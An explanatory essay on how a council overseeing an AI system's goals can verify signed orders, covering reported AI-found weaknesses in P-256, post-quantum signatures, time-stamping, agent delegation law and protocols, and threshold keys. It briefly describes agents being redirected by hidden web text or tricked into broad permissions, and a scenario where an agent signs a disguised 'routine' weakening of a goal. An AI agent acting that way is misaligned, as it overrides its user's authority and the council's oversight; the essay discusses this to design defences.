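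The council can use the same method, but members must compare the whole hash. If they compare only the first four characters, an attacker can add spaces and commas to a malicious order until the first four characters of its hash match those of the genuine order's hash. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16^4 = 65,536 attempts. Matching 20 characters of a given order's hash takes about 2^80 attempts, but an attacker who helped to draft the genuine order can vary both texts until some pair matches, which takes only about 2^40 attempts, or a trillion. An ordinary graphics card can do that quickly. If members compare all 64 characters of a common 256-bit hash, this attack takes about 2^128 attempts.

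Banks have an easier version of the problem. Since 2019, European Union rules have required that the code a customer uses to approve an online payment be specific to the amount and the payee. The bank must tell her both, and any change to either invalidates the code, so the bank will reject it if malware redirects the payment after she has approved it. If malware redirects the payment earlier, the message on her phone shows the wrong payee and she has a chance to notice. This works because only the amount and the payee matter, and both fit on a small screen.

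In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (2015), David Basin, Saša Radomirović and Michael Schläpfer asked when a person using an untrusted computer can communicate securely with a server. They modelled a person who can't do cryptography in her head, a computer that an attacker may control, an honest server and a device that the person can trust, and worked out which connections among the four make secure communication possible.

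A better password wouldn't be enough, because the computer can capture it as the member types and attach it to a different order. She needs a way to approve orders without trusting the computer, such as a trusted device with a screen and buttons, where she can read the order and approve it. For a simple choice, the clerk could instead post her a sheet of paper that lists one secret code for approving order 17 and another for rejecting it. If she types the rejection code, the computer can block her message, but it can't turn her answer into an approval, because it doesn't have the approval code. The sheet would also have to describe the order, or the computer could show her a false one.

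People also need an accurate display when they approve actions proposed by an AI system. Breckenridge and colleagues addressed this kind of approval in October 2026.

### Weaknesses that AI labs have found

A member's signature is only as secure as the mathematics behind it, even if the display is perfect and the device never leaves her hand. Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that for many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. They can't prove that the problem is hard. They believe it is because capable people have tried to solve it and failed, and AI models are now trying too.

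On 2 December 2026 the White House cyber office, the US cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

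Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so every correct implementation of an affected scheme has them. The companies said the post-quantum standards are unaffected. They are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. By comparison, an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2031 to replace the digital signatures in their most important systems.

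Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected schemes or gave the cost of an attack. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders therefore have to work from clues, most of which concern elliptic-curve signatures. These do the same job as RSA but use much shorter keys, and many passkeys and signing devices use a version called P-256.

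In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, points to a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for. The list includes P-256 and similar curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and large RSA keys, so the NSA could have issued the same list without any new attack.

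A day after Hurst wrote that, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' keys) that use P-256 keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, observes that Chrome will still trust authorities with 2048-bit RSA keys. By the usual estimates P-256 is stronger than 2048-bit RSA, so Google's choice makes little sense unless P-256 has lost strength. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writes that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected.

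Together these clues make a weakness in 256-bit curves likely, but they do not show that RSA is safe. Ma reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA could be at risk too.

Attacks that break P-256 could differ greatly in how practical they are. The best published general attack takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would rightly call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. Nobody outside a small group knows where in this range the new attacks fall, if they affect P-256 at all. Valsorda suggests that the agencies' wording would fit an attack that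 only a few organisations can afford. Those organisations might well consider control over a powerful AI system worth the price.

### The post-quantum standards

The NSA recommends ML-DSA as the replacement for most signatures. For signing software, its list also includes LMS and XMSS (Stern, 2026). ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions.

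The NSA's advice at first surprised Schneier, because newer algorithms have had less study and so might be easier for AI to break. Days before the government's announcement, Anthropic had published work on lattices that it said would "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind that ML-DSA uses. But the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe, according to SMBlog. Valsorda finds the result mildly encouraging, since it shows that the labs have been attacking these schemes and that this is the best attack they have found.

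NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objected that the assessment seemed to cover only the published lattice work and not the undisclosed findings. The joint statement of 5 December answered his objection, but outsiders still can't check the answer.

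A council that signs a few orders a year can require each member to sign with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, and accept an order only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes, so the council's security doesn't depend on one branch of mathematics. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra size matters for a busy website, but not for a file of council orders. If the hash-based scheme is LMS or XMSS, the signing device must never use the same one-time key twice. Restoring the device from an old backup could make it reuse a key, and an attacker might then be able to forge a signature.

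### What happens to old signatures

When a signature scheme is broken, genuine signatures still pass verification, but so do new forgeries. Suppose that by 2031 anyone can calculate a P-256 secret key from the public one. A forger works out a former council member's key and uses it to sign an order dated March 2025. The clerk's program accepts it. The date doesn't prove when the order was signed, because the forger typed it. He could then demand that the engineers "restore" goals that no council ever approved. A member who regrets a genuine order from 2025 could also claim that someone forged it.

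The council can prevent both if, before forgery becomes possible, it creates evidence of which signatures already exist. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a method in 1991, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, and a company they founded later published hashes of its customers' documents in the classified pages of The New York Times. The clerk could do something similar this month by putting every past order and its signatures into one file, computing the file's hash and having the hash printed in a newspaper. A forger in 2031 can make a perfect signature on an order dated 2025, but if he adds the order to the file, its hash will no longer match the one in the libraries' copies of the newspaper.

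A time-stamping service can do this more conveniently by signing the hash and the date with its own key. That key should use a post-quantum scheme. The clerk has to get a new time stamp before either the service's scheme or the hash function weakens.

The failure of a signature scheme does less harm to old signatures than the failure of encryption does to old messages. A time stamp made early enough still shows that a signature was made before the scheme failed, whereas an adversary who recorded encrypted messages years ago can read them once the encryption fails.

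It is hard to know how early a time stamp must be. Anthropic and OpenAI won't give the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody else can tell when forgery first became possible. Somebody may also have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet, a possibility Soghoian raises about the NSA without evidence that it happened. A time stamp from December 2026 therefore proves that an order wasn't forged in 2031, but it doesn't quite prove that nobody forged it in November 2026. To prove that, the council would need its other records, such as the clerk's log and the notices to members.

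### Why new keys mean new identity checks

A member can replace her key by using the old one to sign a message that contains the new one, then sending it to the records office. This works only while nobody else can forge her old signature. A forger could send the same message with his own key in it, and the office couldn't tell the two messages apart. It would then have to identify her again without relying on the old key, just as it would if she had lost it.

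Identifying five members again takes an afternoon, but if a country had to do it for 20 million people at ten minutes each, it would take about 3.3 million hours, or around 2,000 staff working for a year. Attackers could also exploit that year, because millions of people would be expecting a message about replacing their keys.

Estonia faced a smaller version of this problem in 2017, when researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 identity cards. The chips chose the prime numbers for their RSA keys so badly that an attacker with a lot of computing power could calculate a card's secret key from its public one, although RSA itself was sound. The government suspended the affected certificates that November, and people could load new keys online or at an office. The new keys used the elliptic curve P-384, which the NSA still accepts. Officials knew of no misuse, so they could treat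 the people holding the cards as the rightful owners. They would have had much less reason to do so after a wave of forgeries.

Issuing new keys doesn't help until the office stops accepting the old ones. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates from an old authority, every browser user who still trusts that authority is exposed, even if they also trust its replacement. The same is true of the council's register. If the clerk accepts either an old or a new signature from each member during the changeover, a forger will use the old kind. Requiring both is safer because a forger then has to forge the stronger one too.

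The records office should begin with the key it uses to sign the register, because a forger who breaks that key can list any five people he likes, whereas breaking one member's key lets him impersonate only that member. Google has set similar priorities for Chrome, which will reject P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities but let individual websites keep theirs for now. Even this narrower rule affects about one in four unexpired certificates on the web, according to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, though nearly all of them will expire before the deadline.

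Members may need new devices as well as new keys. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. A member with such a chip could become less safe by moving to a stronger key stored in an ordinary file, which malware can copy for nothing. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a security chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the attacker needs the chip. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the old key in the chip is still safer than the stronger key in a file. Nobody has published the cost of breaking P-256, so the council should buy new devices now and keep using the old ones, in front of the clerk, until the new ones arrive.

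## Instructions that arrive through an AI agent

A member whose key is secure and whose screen accurately shows what is being signed may still let an AI agent sign for her. The signature will pass every cryptographic check, but the clerk still has to work out how much of the decision was the member's own.

### How much she leaves to the agent

Suppose a council member needs a train to the next meeting. She could use an agent in any of four ways.

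- The agent fills in a booking, and she reads it and presses the button.
- She chooses the 8:10 on Tuesday for £62 and tells the agent to buy that ticket.
- She tells it to book travel for every meeting, on any train that arrives by ten and costs under £100.
- She tells it to look after her council work, and it works out whether the meeting is worth attending.

There are three main views about when an act carried out through an AI agent counts as the user's own. On the instrument view, a program is like a typewriter, and whatever it does is its user's act. On the authority view, an act is the user's if she authorised it or led others to think she had. On the personal-decision view, which the Office of Legal Counsel applied to presidents signing bills, other people may carry out the user's decision, but she has to make it herself.

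| What the agent does | Instrument view | Authority view | Personal-decision view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, and she approves | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Carries out one act she approved | Hers | Hers, if it did what she approved | Hers, if nothing was left to decide |
| Acts within standing limits | Hers | Hers inside the limits, and sometimes outside them | Hers only if the limits settle each case |
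| Decides for her | Hers | Hers, if she gave it that much authority | Not hers |

The instrument view does little harm when the order is for a train ticket, because the railway gets its money and she bears the consequences of choosing a bad agent. The view suits the council's orders much less well, because the results affect other people.

### What agency law offers

Courts have long used agency law to decide when one person's act binds another. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, explains how American courts apply it online. An agent has actual authority to do something if what the principal (the person he acts for) has communicated leads him to reasonably believe that she wants him to do it. He has apparent authority if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe he is authorised.

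A man using an email address at a firm called Recovery Express arranged to buy old railcars for scrap from a railway company. He took the cars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. He did not work for Recovery Express, which had only let him use its office and email. The railway sued the firm and lost. The court reasoned that if a company email address were enough to give someone authority, a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

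An older case had the opposite outcome. Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to hire singers, but allowed him to promise payment only out of what each recital earned. He hired them on ordinary terms instead, and the court held the company to those terms because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. A limit written only into an AI agent's instructions is similarly hidden from outsiders.

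The third tool is ratification. If someone acts on a person's behalf without authority, that person can adopt the act afterwards, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. The person adopting it has to know the important facts and can't accept only the favourable parts of a deal.

All three tools are hard to apply to software because American law doesn't treat a program as an agent. An agent has to be a person who can hold rights and owe duties. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, and concludes that its user bears the consequences of a malfunction even if nobody could have foreseen it. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own business, but the user of a program has no such defence. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and a court can't easily ask that about software. It could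 instead ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood the same instruction.

The comparison with a typewriter worked better when programs followed fixed rules. South points out that clicking a button clearly grants permission, while someone who forwards a long email thread to an AI agent leaves the agent to work out what she has permitted. There is still a good argument for treating the agent as the user's instrument, because she chose it and benefits from it, whereas a shopkeeper can't inspect its instructions. But she can't foresee everything it will do either, and a stranger can sometimes redirect it by hiding text in a web page. The law of fraud should protect her from a seller who plants such text, though it helps less if the agent misunderstood her.

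### Contracts that nobody read

American legislators settled part of this question before today's AI agents existed. Section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* allows two programs to make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also make one. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Although Massachusetts's provision on attribution doesn't mention electronic agents, its version of Section 14 does (Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*), so an agent there can at least make contracts.

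Section 14 rules out only the objection that no human looked at the deal. Anyone relying on the contract must still show that the program was the other party's. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

The Act protects people from their own mistakes better than from their agents' mistakes. Suppose a woman types 1,000 into a shop's automated order form when she means 100, and the form gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. If her AI agent orders 1,000 because it misread her note, this protection doesn't apply. She has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually gives less protection to someone whose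 own side made the error.

Companies have also denied responsibility for what their software says. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.

The council can't borrow Section 14 for its orders. It covers contracts, and a vote to change an AI system's goals isn't one.

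### A separate credential for the agent

If an agent logs in with its user's password, the service can't tell the two apart. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor's AI agent that uses the doctor's own login. The patient portal gives the agent the full file, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had identified the agent as text-only, it could have requested that a person watch the video.

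Their proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people log in to one site with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar. A council member would use it as follows.

1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token containing information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets a token of its own, with an identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do.
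3. She signs a third token, the delegation. It contains hashes of the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It also lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or an address where services can check whether she has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens when it makes a request. The service checks the signatures, the hashes and the dates, compares the request with the permissions, and keeps a record.

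Agents can also pass work to other agents. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a project-management agent requests financial data from an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies with an exact list of the access it infers it has been given, such as permission to read the amounts and vendor names in one set of transactions. The user or the first agent approves the list, and the exchange goes into the log, so an investigator can later trace a payment back to a person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

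These tokens make a borrowed act visible, which is a large improvement on a shared password. They prove that someone with access to the member's account and signing key gave this agent these permissions. They don't prove that a particular request is one she would want, or even one the rules allow. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, state the gap formally. If a user *U* delegates a power *κ* to an agent *A*, it doesn't follow that a request *q* from that agent is authorised:

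Delegate(*U*, *A*, *κ*) ⇏ Authorised(*q*).

Whether an agent's request is allowed may depend on the file it wants to change, the risk at that moment and the version of the policy in force. One proposal is for the agent to attach a zero-knowledge proof that this particular request satisfies the policy, so that it needn't reveal private details. The prototype doesn't yet cover the circumstances of the request. The method also needs someone to write a policy that gives a definite yes or no.

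### Limits in ordinary language

A computer can easily enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder and not another, but "don't share anything sensitive" is harder to enforce because someone has to interpret "sensitive". South and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language aren't reliable enough to be the only limit on an agent. They would base security on lists of the files, tools and accounts the agent may use. The user could still describe what she wants in plain words, and a language model would turn her description into a list for her to check before it took effect.

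They acknowledge several weaknesses in this approach. The person reviewing a long list may overlook a mistake, an attacker may trick the model into writing a list that is too generous, and the list omits folders created later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may still select the permissions in newer designs. The cryptography stops anyone from widening the permissions later, but it can't correct a bad initial choice.

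An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose an agent judges whether each request is "routine" and wrongly accepts a disguised one only 1% of the time. If an attacker sends 200 differently worded requests and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances against a fixed list.

Even exact limits can fail if different services check them separately. Suppose an agent may spend £1,000 in total and sends orders for £700 to two shops at the same time. Each order is within the limit, but together they come to £1,400. The system Blackburn and colleagues propose would set aside the first £700 centrally before issuing a single-use credential for the purchase, so the second order would fail. It would also check the agent's authority against the same company records it uses for human delegates.

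### Signed mandates for payments

Shopping is a good test of these ideas because prices and products are easy to state exactly. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is now taking over its standardisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two kinds of signed permission, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for that purchase.

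If the customer is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket. The agent passes the signed basket to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The customer sees the final items and price there and signs both mandates. Each mandate includes a hash of the basket, so if an item or price changes, the hash no longer matches. This is the second of the four ways to use an agent, because the customer has approved one exact purchase.

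If she won't be present, she signs "open" mandates that contain conditions instead of a final basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, close to the main stage. Before she signs, the agent must tell her how it has interpreted her request. The mandates also name the agent's public key, so another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as practical. When the agent finds tickets, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The shop and the payment companies then check both signatures and whether the purchase meets her conditions. If the shop is unsure what she meant, it can make her come back and confirm.

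The price limit is easy to check. "Close to the main stage" can be checked only if someone turns it into a list of seating blocks, because every condition in a mandate needs an exact method of evaluation. The agent decides anything that hasn't been turned into such a condition, so a signed mandate for two seats at $990 at the back of the hall could be valid.

The protocol also relies a good deal on trust. One company may supply both the shopping agent and the trusted surface. A shop may accept a mandate because it trusts the company that provides the agent, without checking a key that belongs to the customer. The protocol forbids an agent from reusing open mandates unless the first purchase has failed, but a faulty agent might do so anyway. Blackburn and colleagues cite work that adds a technical control to AP2 to enforce single use, because simultaneous requests could otherwise let an agent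 reuse an authorisation.

### A human being somewhere behind the agent

Some services only need to stop one person from sending them 10,000 agents, and don't need to know what the user has authorised. World, whose Orb enrols people by scanning their irises, released AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, it lets an agent prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who.

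Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains how this works on Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents. A person verifies once with an Orb, then registers the address of a digital wallet, in effect a public key, in a public list. The agent signs each request with the wallet's secret key, including the web address it wants and a short time limit so that nobody can reuse the message. Browserbase checks the signature and the list.

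The person who registered the wallet's key doesn't take part in any later request. She may be asleep, have forgotten about the agent, have sold the key, or have died. The proof shows that a real person once registered this key and that whoever holds it now made this request. That is enough to hand out scarce goods fairly. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports on a trial in which agents bought 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified person, and running extra agents didn't get anyone a second hat.

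AgentKit has a separate function that asks a human to approve a particular action, such as a purchase above a set price. AiNews' *World ID Expands Human Verification for AI Agents and Apps* reports that a service can verify the proof of approval later. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) adds that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on such tools. Proof of approval is much better evidence of human involvement, because someone responded to the specific action. But like any proof of personhood, it doesn't identify that person. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World now offers agent verification to banks too. A bank has to know whose money it is moving, so it would have to link each World ID to a named account.

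### Acts that nobody may delegate

Some acts, such as making a will, don't count if anyone else performs them, however clear the permission. English law lets another person sign a will for the testator in his presence and at his direction, but he has to decide who gets his property. Caleb Diplock, who died in 1936, left most of his estate to whatever "charitable or benevolent" causes his executors might choose. The House of Lords held the gift invalid in 1944, after the executors had already paid large sums to charities. Diplock could have let them choose among charities, because courts had worked out what counts as a charity. But courts had not set similar limits on what counts as "benevolent", so the executors would have been making his will for him.

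One reason for the rule is that a testator is dead by the time anyone disputes the will, so he can't correct an agent who misunderstood his wishes or put the agent's own interests first. There are exceptions, such as in England, where a court may make a will for a person who no longer has the mental capacity to make one, after hearing from those affected. This suggests that the lack of supervision is a greater concern than the use of a substitute.

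The usual reasons for restricting who can cast another person's vote are equality and protection from pressure. If people could hand over their votes freely, an employer or a party could collect them. English law forbids anyone to vote on behalf of an adult who lacks the capacity to decide, and no court can authorise it. But a British voter who can't get to the polling station may appoint a proxy, who can act for at most four people. This limit makes it hard to collect many votes, but it would do little to prevent that if the proxy were a program anyone could copy.

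Company boards are the closest comparison for the council. In American companies, shareholders can vote by proxy, but directors generally can't. A shareholder votes in her own interest and can let someone else represent it. But a company chooses a director for her judgment and expects her to hear her colleagues' views before she decides. A proxy with fixed instructions can't change its vote in response to the discussion, and one without instructions substitutes its own judgment for hers.

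An AI agent trained on years of a council member's messages might predict her vote correctly 97% of the time. Most of the votes it gets right will be easy ones, and its errors will probably cluster in unusual cases, where the council most needs her to think. Even a perfect prediction of what she would decide today doesn't account for what she might decide after a colleague points out a problem.

### "Approve routine changes"

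Suppose the council also has a lighter rule for technical maintenance, under which members may approve changes from their own computers. One member gives her agent access to her key and tells it to "approve routine changes". The agent then receives and signs a request titled "Routine tidying of goal 7", which replaces "must not" with "should avoid" in one sentence of the system's standing goals.

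On the instrument view, she has approved the change. Under agency law, the answer depends first on what a sensible assistant would have understood her to mean. A careful one would have noticed that the requester had chosen the word "routine", and that relaxing a prohibition is never routine. The agent therefore probably lacked actual authority. The engineers might still argue that she made the agent look authorised by letting it use her key, but they know that under the council's clause nobody may decide for a member, so they couldn't reasonably have relied on that appearance. On the personal-decision view, the signature doesn't count because she never saw the text. Under the clause, that view applies to changes to the goals.

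The engineers can apply the clause only if they know that an agent signed. If the agent had used a separate credential of the kind South and colleagues propose, the clerk's program could have rejected the signature. But it used the member's own key, so the signature looks like hers. In this case, the clause protects the council by requiring members to sign changes to the goals in front of the clerk, so the attacker's best chance is to get the change handled as maintenance.

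The council therefore shouldn't rely on a title or an agent to determine which rule applies. The clerk can compute the hash of the goals file before and after each proposed change, and send the change through the full procedure if the two hashes differ. He should also hash every file that the goals refer to, because otherwise an attacker could change the definition of a word in the goals without changing the goals file.

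For maintenance, the member can replace "routine" with a list of what her agent may do. It might be allowed to renew security certificates and change meeting dates, up to three times a week until the end of January, and have to ask her about anything else. She should limit the total as well as each item, because an agent that may approve any change of up to 20 words can rewrite a 200-word rule by approving ten changes.

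When she finds out about goal 7, she may like the new wording and offer to approve it. Later approval would be enough for a train ticket, but here the council should require her to sign a new order, which takes effect only after the usual two days. If later approval could make an invalid order valid, engineers would have a reason to change the system before getting signatures.

The council could safely let her agent object on her behalf. The agent could read each notice from the clerk within seconds and pause any order she hadn't mentioned to it until she had looked at the order herself. A mistaken objection would then delay the order by a day or so. The clerk should allow only one such pause per order, or someone who took over the agent could block the council indefinitely.

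## Decisions by several people: quorums, ceremonies and votes

The council requires three of its five members to sign because any one of them may lose her key, believe a forged briefing or leave everything to an agent. The rule helps only if these failures rarely affect three members at once.

### Splitting one key among several people

Under the council's clause, each member signs with her own key and a program at the records office counts the valid signatures, so the file shows who signed. But an engineer who controls that program can make it accept a decision with only two signatures, or with none.

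A threshold scheme removes that weakness. It splits a secret, such as the key that unlocks the AI system's goals file, so that any *k* of *n* people can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979, in *How to Share a Secret*. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a curve of the form *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*².

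Suppose the secret is the number 7. A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and calculates each member's share from

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²,

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. For member 1, *f*(1) is 12, so her share is 1. The five shares are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. If members 1, 2 and 3 meet, they can work out

3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26,

which is 7 more than a multiple of 11, so the secret is 7. Any other three members can do the same with different multipliers. If only members 1 and 2 meet, they can get as far as *f*(3) − 27. But *f*(3) could be any number from 0 to 10, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they are no better off than someone guessing. Real schemes use a prime number with dozens of digits in place of 11. Unlike a digital signature, this protection doesn't rest on the belief that some mathematical problem is hard,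 so no mathematical discovery can break it.

When three members combine their shares, one computer holds the whole secret, and malware could copy it. A threshold signature scheme avoids this by having each member's device use its share to compute part of a signature. The parts are then combined without the key ever existing in one place. The finished signature usually doesn't show which members took part, so the council would still want separate signatures as a record of who approved an order. It could use a split key to make sure that nobody can load new goals without the council.

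Shares also keep working after their holders leave office. If the secret stays the same, three former members can meet and recover it. The council has to change the secret whenever its membership changes, or at least issue new shares and make sure former members destroy the old ones.

### Why independence matters more than the count

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each member, by stealing her key or winning her over, and that these chances are independent. He gets three or more members with probability

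10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

That is about one-fortieth of the risk with a single signer. If there is also a 2% chance of a single deception that fools all five members, an example of common-cause failure, the total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the shared deception.

| What the council does | Chance that an attacker gets enough members |
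|---|---|
| Keeps three of five | 2.1% |
| Requires four of five | 2.0% |
| Keeps three of five and cuts each member's own risk from 5% to 1% | 2.0% |
| Keeps three of five and cuts the shared risk from 2% to 1% | 1.1% |

Requiring a fourth signature achieves almost nothing here, and it lets two absent members block every order. The council would do much better to look for things that its members all rely on. In the Bybit theft, several people with separate devices relied on one website to show them what they were signing. The five members may also rely on one help desk, one briefing or one AI assistant that summarises orders for them. If all their keys use the same algorithm, a mathematical discovery that breaks the algorithm defeats all five keys.

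Members could use devices from different manufacturers and get summaries from different people. Complete independence would be a mistake, though, because members who never talk can't warn each other about an error. Each member could read the order and write down any doubts alone before the group discusses it.

### When a key holder loses a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, used Helios, an online system that encrypts every vote, for its leadership election in the autumn of 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key, and reading the result required all three parts. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, so nobody could read the result.

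The association cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and the same electoral roll. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the association wrote clearer instructions for his colleagues and successor. It also changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could read the result.

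The association had required all three parts of the decryption key so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes. Under the new rule, any two can, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another reader suggested appointing five trustees and requiring three. Suppose each trustee has a 3% chance of losing their part and a 3% chance of being willing to cheat, all independently.

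| Rule | Nobody can read the result | Enough trustees are willing to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 8.7% | 0.003% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A three-of-five quorum protects better than a two-of-three quorum against both cheating and accidents, but it requires two more trustworthy people. The cryptographers' old rule was the best defence against cheating, but under it one ordinary accident stopped the election.

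Keeping several copies of a key doesn't guarantee access to it, because all the copies can fail. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't count 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), which five other cantons wrote to review their own procedures, explains that counting needs two passwords, one held by the canton's administrators and one by its electoral commission. Each password has 50 characters so that nobody can memorise it. Those five cantons store each password on three USB sticks with PIN codes. Basel lost access to the administrators' password. Its spokesman said officials had three sticks and the correct code, but none of the sticks worked.

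If each stick had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail about once in a million elections, so they almost certainly failed for a shared reason. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the Swiss voting system, suggests that somebody deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, as the sticks in the other cantons do after ten wrong attempts. That is a conjecture, and a faulty batch would also explain the failure. Swissinfo reported that prosecutors opened a criminal investigation and spoke of an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Basel suspended its e-voting trial, but Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that the five other cantons want to expand theirs.

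Those cantons now also store the administrators' password on an offline computer with an encrypted disk. That is better than a fourth stick, because a defect in the sticks won't affect the computer. But the administrators keep both the computer and the sticks in a safe they are responsible for, so the extra copy gives little protection against someone who can get into that safe.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

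The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures protect these translations from forgery, and the signatures ultimately depend on a single key for the root, the top of the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, uses this key only at formal meetings, usually held every three months.

No one at the meeting can use the key alone. It sits inside a tamper-resistant device that works only when people insert three of seven smart cards. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* describes how the organisers protect the cards. The cards are in deposit boxes inside a safe, and each box needs two keys, one held by the ICANN official who runs the ceremony and one by a volunteer from the internet community. Two other officials open the safes, and an outside auditor watches.

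Verisign, which maintains the root's records, prepares the request for signatures in advance. At the ceremony, its representative reads the request's hash aloud so that everyone can compare it with the hash on the screen. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) gives two reasons for meeting in person, to produce the signatures and to provide transparency. ICANN also broadcasts the ceremony. Viewers can't check the mathematics by eye, but an expert who sees a departure from the published script can ask about it in public.

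The volunteers live in different countries so that no single event is likely to affect all of them, but the pandemic did in the spring of 2020, when hardly anyone could travel. The next ceremony was due on 23 April, and the existing signatures lasted only until the end of June. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reports that the organisation's board feared that parts of the internet would fail in July.

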